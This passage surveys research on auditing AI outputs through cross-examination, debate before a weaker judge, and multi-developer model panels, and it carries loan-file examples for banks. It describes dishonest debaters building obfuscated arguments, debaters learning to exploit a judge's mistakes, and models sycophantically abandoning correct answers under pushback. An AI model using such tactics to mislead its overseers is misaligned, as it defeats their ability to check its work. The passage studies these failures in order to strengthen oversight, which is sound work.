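Suppose a model summarises a loan file and gives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as 31%. The examiner model prompts it for the monthly income and gets 5,200, then for the monthly debt payments and gets 2,050. Those figures give a ratio of 39%, which contradicts the summary. The examiner has detected an error without access to the file, but someone must still open the file to learn which of the three numbers is wrong.

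Now suppose that the payslip shows regular pay of 5,200 and a one-off bonus of 1,400, and the model has misread the total of 6,600 as the regular monthly income. When questioned, the model gives an income of 6,600 and debts of 2,050, for a debt-to-income ratio of 31%. Asked for the annual income, it gives 79,200, which is twelve times 6,600. Because these answers are consistent, the examiner accepts the ratio. It could find the correct ratio, 39%, only by checking the payslip.

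Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness when they read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases in which the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the questions wrongly. For example, one model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, and when asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it again answered eight. (It has six.)

Questioning can therefore expose an error only if the error conflicts with something else the examinee will say. A stronger examiner can find more of these conflicts, but it cannot recover a fact about the file that none of the answers contains.

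It is hard to know how many errors are consistent in this way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 15 extra times and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many of the recurring ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, repeating questions will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

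Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much a model's answers vary. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the model's wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the model repeated the same wrong answer. Cross-examination should do somewhat better on repeated errors, because a model may give the same wrong answer 15 times and still contradict it when asked about a related fact.

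### When the examiner comes from another developer

A second model may contain knowledge that the first lacks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time to some questions, and Meta's Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated that error on only 9.6% of them. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect wrong answers from the internal activity of the model that gave them, then added the activity of a second model reading the same answers. With different datasets for training and testing, this raised AUROC on repeated errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

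Other researchers have simply compared different models' answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that checks on one model's consistency are close to the best they can do, and that comparison with a second model adds information. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, checked each sentence of an answer against answers from several models. Their method caught 53% of the faulty answers, and 84% of its flags were correct. When a single model supplied all the comparison answers, these figures fell to 52% and 77%, so using several models mainly reduced false flags.

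Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models gained most from a verifier in a different model family and least from checking their own solutions. The verifiers judged each solution once and asked no questions.

All these tests used general knowledge or problems that the second model could solve for itself. No developer's model can supply a particular loan applicant's income from its training. If the examiner gets all its facts about the file from the examinee, and the examinee consistently misreads the file, both models will miss the error even if they have nothing in common.

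### What outside evidence adds

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had the same judge models assess answers with and without the source material the answers had to respect. On one benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, and chance is 50%. One of the judges cost more than ten times as much as the cheapest, but the higher price did not make up for the missing source.

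One of their examples resembles the loan file. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. In three runs, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the researchers also gave the judge the passages, it identified one that included a price range per square foot.

A smaller experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap on questions about scientists. Detectors that relied on the model's uncertainty scored an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, while checks against the scientists' profiles scored 0.72 to 0.99.

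An examiner can also draw its questions from the document. In *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), a model writes yes-or-no questions from a source text and answers them using only the summary, then does the reverse. If a source question gets the answer "no", the summary contradicts the source, and if it gets "don't know", the summary has left something out. In the loan case, the question "Is the regular monthly income 5,200?" would expose the misreading. The method caught 66% of the factual errors that people had marked in news summaries. It caught 86% of errors about names and other entities but only 34% of those in which a word such as "she" referred to the wrong person.

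Different kinds of evidence catch different mistakes. With a calculator, the examiner can avoid division errors but would still confirm the 31% in the second loan case. By checking the payslip, the examiner can find that the examinee misread it, but not that the applicant forged it. To detect a forgery, the examiner needs a record that the examinee never used, such as a tax return.

The examiner may not need the whole file. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by two to five percentage points. However, if the examinee's own search tool chooses that 11%, the examiner may never see the page that the examinee missed.

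A model may trust the wrong source even when it has the right records. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) describes tests on company sales files in which someone with an interest in the outcome had called an unacceptable deal acceptable. The model still accepted such claims when it was given the records. It caught 2 of 31 contradictions when left to reason by itself, while a procedure that changed its task caught 28 of the same 31. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a related failure, in which models acting as judges often ignored the reference answer they were supposed to apply when it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

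For the loan file, it would be safer to have one program extract the income from the payslip and another do the division, and to use the examiner for what those programs cannot settle. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends a similar approach for finance, in which model judges complement fixed checks and expert review.

### When a correct model gives way

Questioning can also make a model change a correct answer. The examiner may then wrongly classify the change as a contradiction and flag a sound claim. If the examined model is allowed to revise its work, the bank may get a wrong figure instead of a right one.

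A model can be right to change its answer under cross-examination. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *rational updating*, in which a model corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence, from *unsupported yielding*, in which it drops a correct answer although the challenger has offered no new information. A good examinee would update rationally without yielding to unsupported challenges.

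Small models often abandon correct answers when challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases when a user pushed back. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one in only 12.5% and 14% of cases. At those rates, pushing back raises accuracy only if the model is initially right less than about a quarter of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones.

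Models vary widely in how often they abandon a correct answer when challenged. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a plausible argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. With reasoning modes switched off, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its answer 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 23% and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%. The average rate across the models was 21% in elementary mathematics but 75% in professional law, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use cross-examination to audit legal or compliance advice.

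Some of the arguments came from other models, including ones from different developers. In these cases, the choice of challenged model explained 77% of the variation, and the choice of arguing model only 12%. A bank worried about false contradictions should therefore test how consistently the examined model holds its answers under challenge before looking for an examining model that argues less forcefully.

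*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows why a single sycophancy rate per model is not enough. The researchers challenged eleven recent models and compared each reply with one from an identical conversation without the challenge. Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions with known answers. Under most of the polite challenges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without a challenge, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without recalculating. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

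An examiner can reduce the risk by asking for figures and the steps behind them, without hinting that the answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3 to prove the claim wrong but told ChatGPT to verify it. GPT-3 rejected more of the correct claims, about 5% to 20% by the calculation above, though differences between the models could also explain this. Asking the same question again in neutral words, as Huang and Zhang's control does, helps separate ordinary variation from the effect of pressure.

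An examiner that cannot see the source should refer doubtful answers to someone who can open the file, rather than have the examinee rewrite them. Kumar and colleagues let a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When they only told the system to revise, the share rose to 87%.

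Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the models that were hardest to sway also wrote some of the most persuasive arguments for wrong answers. This is particularly dangerous when cross-examination is part of a debate and the judge cannot check the facts.

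## Debate between models before a judge who knows less

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. Bank examiners are often in that position. In an automated audit, the judge may instead be a small, cheap model.

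Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing flaws in the other's case. Irving and colleagues wanted to train models on this game, and thought a trained model could then answer without debating. An audit would instead use the debate to check a particular answer, as the experiments described below do.

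"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the single line of argument on which the debaters disagree, rather than weigh everything there is to know about both places.

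The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar's story has to fit everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. Without an opponent, the truth may have little advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which language models tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure of their answer, the models argued as persuasively for false claims as for true ones. False claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth.

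### What the mathematics promises

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve simple problems alone, and harder ones if a model supplies an answer with a proof to check. With two opposed models making one statement each, the answer to a question q is "yes" if:

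∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, Alice has some statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further statement adds another quantifier ("for some" or "for every"). If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponentially many steps.

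For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some 300-digit number. Nobody could list them all to check her total, but she must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 1,000 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

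This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge makes no mistake on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real models to match it.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. An audited system should therefore have to state its answer and main reasons before it hears any objection. The liar also could not fake a pixel, and the researchers note that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge is genuine.

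### Why copies of one model can debate

Debate relies on opposed incentives, not on different error profiles. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. A small bank with only one model supplier could therefore run a debate. A model assigned to attack a decision may also search harder for faults than one assigned to review it.

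However, debate cannot expose an error that both debaters miss. In the loan file, a model mistook a total that included a one-off bonus for the applicant's regular pay. If Alice defends the resulting ratio and Bob reads the payslip correctly, Bob can quote the line that lists the bonus. If Bob is a copy of Alice and misreads the payslip in the same way, the error goes unchallenged. Bob still has an incentive to object and may attack something sound instead.

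### Experiments in which the judge could not see the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. They debated for three rounds over which of two answers to a question about the story was right. The judge saw the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text.

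For comparison, the researchers tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks it questions. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer; guessing would score 50%. The last figure for people comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues consider it a minimum.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
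|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where no opponent contradicted the model.

Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Model judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and did best when debaters could only quote. Free argument therefore helped the debater with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. In a bank, the program that checks quotations against the loan file would matter as much as the choice of debaters.

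The researchers also read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause was that the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Giving the debaters opposed incentives was not enough to make the model find the decisive passage.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judge models ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Across the tasks, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Whether debate also improved on a judge answering alone, which is the more important comparison, depended on what the judge could see.

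In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on these tasks, but all four did better when they could read the article themselves. In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. On the text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. On the images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference.

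In most audits, a judge that can read the loan file or patient record should read it. Debate is worth considering when the file is too long for the judge or when the judge is not allowed to see all of it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an arrangement closer to an audit. One debater argued for the answer it preferred, as an audited system would, and the other had to oppose it. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer than when they heard the first model unopposed, but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. The preferred answer was wrong in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the type of task. In a bank where far fewer decisions are wrong, an opponent that must always object would mostly attack sound ones, so an audit should let the opponent concede. The 2018 rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, and Kenton and colleagues propose testing this.

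### Human and AI judges in 2026

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may never be able to change the judge's mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and eight language models.

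The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges had no source text or verified quotations. They chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

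Among the 92 people who simply read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one statement. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A third group of 89 read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 51% on their original question and 58% on the new one, but the 58% was not significantly better than guessing.

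The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them, improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The published percentages imply that accuracy rose from 48% to 59% across all three groups that answered the same question twice, a total of 324 people. Even after the debates, they chose the false statement about four times in ten.

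In some runs, the AI judges used their own knowledge. In others, the researchers instructed them to hold a belief about the general topic, which was true in half of these runs and false in the other half. The table shows the accuracy of the five commercial models before and after the debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Own knowledge | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
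| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

All three small open models became less accurate when they used their own knowledge, but only the drop for Google's Gemma 3 4B was statistically significant. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

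The paper's title overstates these results, since three of the five commercial models improved significantly in one of the two settings. When the models could use their own knowledge, all five ended far ahead of the people. They already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn. The study therefore measures who gains from a debate rather than who judges best.

The assigned beliefs gave the models more room to improve, but they make the results harder to interpret. Under the instructions, a model had to answer from its assigned point of view but also change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have judged badly, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

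Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. This would explain why the model judges of 2024 gained a lot from debate when they could not see the story, but little when nothing was hidden.

### What an agency should ask of a cheap judge

An agency that lets a cheap model decide debates risks having it judge worse with the debate than without it. This happened to the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' tests and to Gemma 3 4B in 2026. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds. The cheap models of late 2026 are much better than these, but the debaters have improved too. The gap between judge and debaters seems to matter, since a judge that is too weak cannot follow the arguments and one as strong as the debaters gains little from them. According to Carro and colleagues,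 a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The agency can test whether debate helps its judge by using decisions whose correct outcome it already knows. The judge should assess them first without help, then with the relevant documents, and then with a debate. If it does best with the documents, as in the 2024 tests, the agency can skip the debate. The test should measure false alarms as well as correctly flagged errors, and present each debate in both orders, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured answers in certain positions. Those judges also preferred longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified.

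Human judges are an alternative for the most important cases, and their confidence gives some indication of when to trust them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. Confidence was less reliable in 2026, when there were no verified quotations. Judgements with a confidence of 85 or more made up just over a quarter of the total, and only 75% of them were right.

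A supplier might also learn to exploit a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training debaters against a weaker model judge made them more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. If an agency's judge is a model that anyone can buy, a supplier can practise against it. The agency would be safer keeping its choice of judge confidential and changing the judge from time to time.

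### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime number example, Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false. But a debater can often know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails.

Suppose a test has shown that a very large number is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime and splits the claim into two statements, that the number has no factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number, and can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

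Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. For every question they studied, a dishonest debater could apparently build an argument with many plausible steps and an error that an equally expert opponent could not find. An error in a bank's long calculation of its required capital could be just as hard to find, even if nobody at the bank meant to mislead.

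One remedy is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, whereas under the 2018 result it could need exponentially many steps. But these protocols need the complete argument, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that it may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

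Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice's argument hides a flaw that neither debater can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to many of the steps, and Alice cannot reliably show that any one of them is unreasonable, so Bob wins without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this on average with about as much computation as Alice uses.

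An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If a conclusion requires 50 independent steps to hold, its probability is 95% when each step has a probability of 99.9%, but only 36% when each has a probability of 98%. Bob can therefore defeat such an argument by casting slight doubt on every step, even if all the steps are true. Arguments about compliance often require every step to hold, because a single breach can make a decision unlawful.

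When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true and false conclusions alike. A dishonest Alice still loses on average, so an auditor would wrongly flag more sound decisions but would not miss more false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects. The proof concerns idealised debaters and does not show how language models would behave under these rules.

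### Discussion that aims at agreement

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several models exchange answers, read one another's reasoning and revise until they agree. The models have no opposing incentives, and there is often no separate judge. Each model may benefit from information in the others' answers, but none has an incentive to keep disagreeing with a mistaken majority.

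*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) reports that Du and colleagues used discussion between models to improve accuracy by 8% to over 30% in 2023. Some of the gains came on problems that every model had initially got wrong. But according to Kenton and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed the same year that on reasoning tasks such discussion did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers. On those tasks, the benefit apparently came from asking several times, not from the discussion.

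Carro and colleagues summarise studies from 2025 that also favour voting. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2%, while seeking consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8%. Kaushal and Singh found that the best single-model baseline did far better than any discussion method they tried.

Carro and colleagues' experiments show that discussion can turn right answers into wrong ones. After the debates described above, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed which statement was true. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three members had been assigned a true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. When consensus was optional, members in a minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one only 18%, although those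 with the right answer had been more confident. Panels that voted without discussion did not lose accuracy, but did not gain significantly either.

A firm that uses several models to check a decision should therefore record each model's answer before the models discuss the decision. A regulator that sees only the final consensus cannot tell whether the models agreed from the start or one identified a fault and then switched to the others' answer.

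Carro and colleagues got a different result with panels that mixed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven, while accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven Claude copies. Members of the mixed panels whose answer was in the minority gave up wrong answers 28% of the time and right ones 11% of the time. In mixed panels of three, the same tendency was too weak to rule out chance. The researchers had also given the members of the mixed panels different personas, with attributes such as religion and political affiliation, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of developers alone.

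## Panels of models from different developers

A bank worried that its auditing system will repeat the mistakes of the system it audits can buy the auditing model from another company, or let several companies' models vote. Researchers have tested hundreds of models and found that models from different developers usually share somewhat fewer errors than models from the same developer. But models from different developers still share far more errors than chance would produce, even though they are trained separately and on partly different data.

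### What a vote of nine judges is worth

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven *model families*, which are groups of models that one developer built on the same or closely related base models. Two judges came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. For two of the three datasets, the judges read a pair of short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For the third, they chose the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

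The table gives the results for 1,000 items from each dataset. The last column shows the estimated majority-vote score for the same judges if their errors had been independent.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text pairs) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (text pairs) | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
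| AlphaNLI (hypotheses) | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the formula for effective votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The judges were wrong on 32% of these items on average. At that error rate and correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 59% of the time.

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would have achieved. Its best member matched it on one dataset and beat it on the other two. But a firm can't simply use the best member, because identifying it requires cases with known answers, and the best member differed between datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. Kohli also notes that earlier work favouring panels compared them with their average member, which is much easier to beat.

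All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. A bank that sends only disputed cases to a human would miss these errors.

Kohli tried several remedies. New wording and more random sampling left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Statistical methods that give some judges more weight closed at most 11% of the shortfall, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a plain vote on another. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective votes to 1.93. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.44 between the two OpenAI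 models.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory of software failures would predict some of this shortfall, since judges fail together when some items are hard for all of them. Kohli estimated each item's difficulty from how much the human labellers disagreed, and found that this explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer grading. However, this measure can miss items that are easy for people but hard for models. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where people saw none. If every model shares this tendency, it would count as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, even if no human found the items difficult.

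On the same measure, ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison favours people because the right answer was whatever most of these labellers chose, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

Kohli's judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and they classified short texts, which is very different from auditing a loan file. The result also held on one different task, in which the judges picked the better of two answers to a prompt. On that task, the panel was worth 2.0 effective votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%.

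### Better models, more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

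Models from the same developer agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, regardless of developer. On the smaller of the two leaderboards, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points of agreement, while pairs of models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared base architecture added 8.

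Models sold under different brand names may not be independent. Google's Text Unicorn and a model sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a bank could have bought both and believed it was getting independent opinions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Plain agreement makes accurate models look alike, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure removes the agreement that chance would produce:

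similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

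The researchers then had nine judge models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. This effect also appeared with models from outside the judge's own family. A firm that changes developer to avoid a model's known preference for its own output may therefore still get a lenient auditor.

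Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. A bank that upgrades its lending model but keeps an old auditing system can therefore expect more false flags.

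*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports similar tests on models that were new in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models, the average error correlation on a mix of easier tests was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Newer models have not become more independent, at least on questions like these, and using models from different families made almost no difference on the harder test.

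Chen thinks buyers should judge a large panel by how often all its models fail on the same question, not by average correlation. When every model fails, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A few of the 17 may be grading errors, because a program graded the answers and Chen acknowledges that such grading is sensitive to how a model writes its answer.

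The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong on half of all cases and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of cases. If instead the first two err independently and the third errs exactly when they are both right or both wrong, every pair still has a correlation of zero, but all three are wrong on 25% of cases. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the actual figure. Anyone who relies on a panel to catch faults should therefore count the faults that the whole panel misses.

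Multiple-choice tests probably underestimate how often a whole panel of models would miss a mistake. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen later removed the options from 79 such questions, and every model failed on 10 of them. With a list of options, some model in a large group will often pick the right one by luck, but an auditor searching a patient record for an unknown mistake has no such list.

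A different type of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, a specialised "decision model", with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On 82 of 83 errors that Jev made with confidence, the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer. On seven sets of graded answers, no panel of these judges clearly beat its best member.

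### When accuracy matters more than diversity

An audit often involves only two models, which is the case Gorbett and colleagues studied. They formed pairs from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in five families. Both models in a pair judged the same true and false claims from five datasets. Most of the results concern the models' internal representations, not their written answers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. They built these probes in two ways.

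| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation. False agreement, the share of false claims that both models accepted, fell by about one point with one type and rose by half a point with the other.

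Correlation between the models' errors accounts for only about half of false agreement in these tests. The other half is the overlap that two models with these error rates would have by chance. Suppose an audited system and its auditing system each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using an auditing system that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

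Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' written answers so that they called as many claims true as the mass-mean probes did. After this adjustment, two models' written answers both called 13.3% of false claims true, compared with 9.1% for the probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the written answers.

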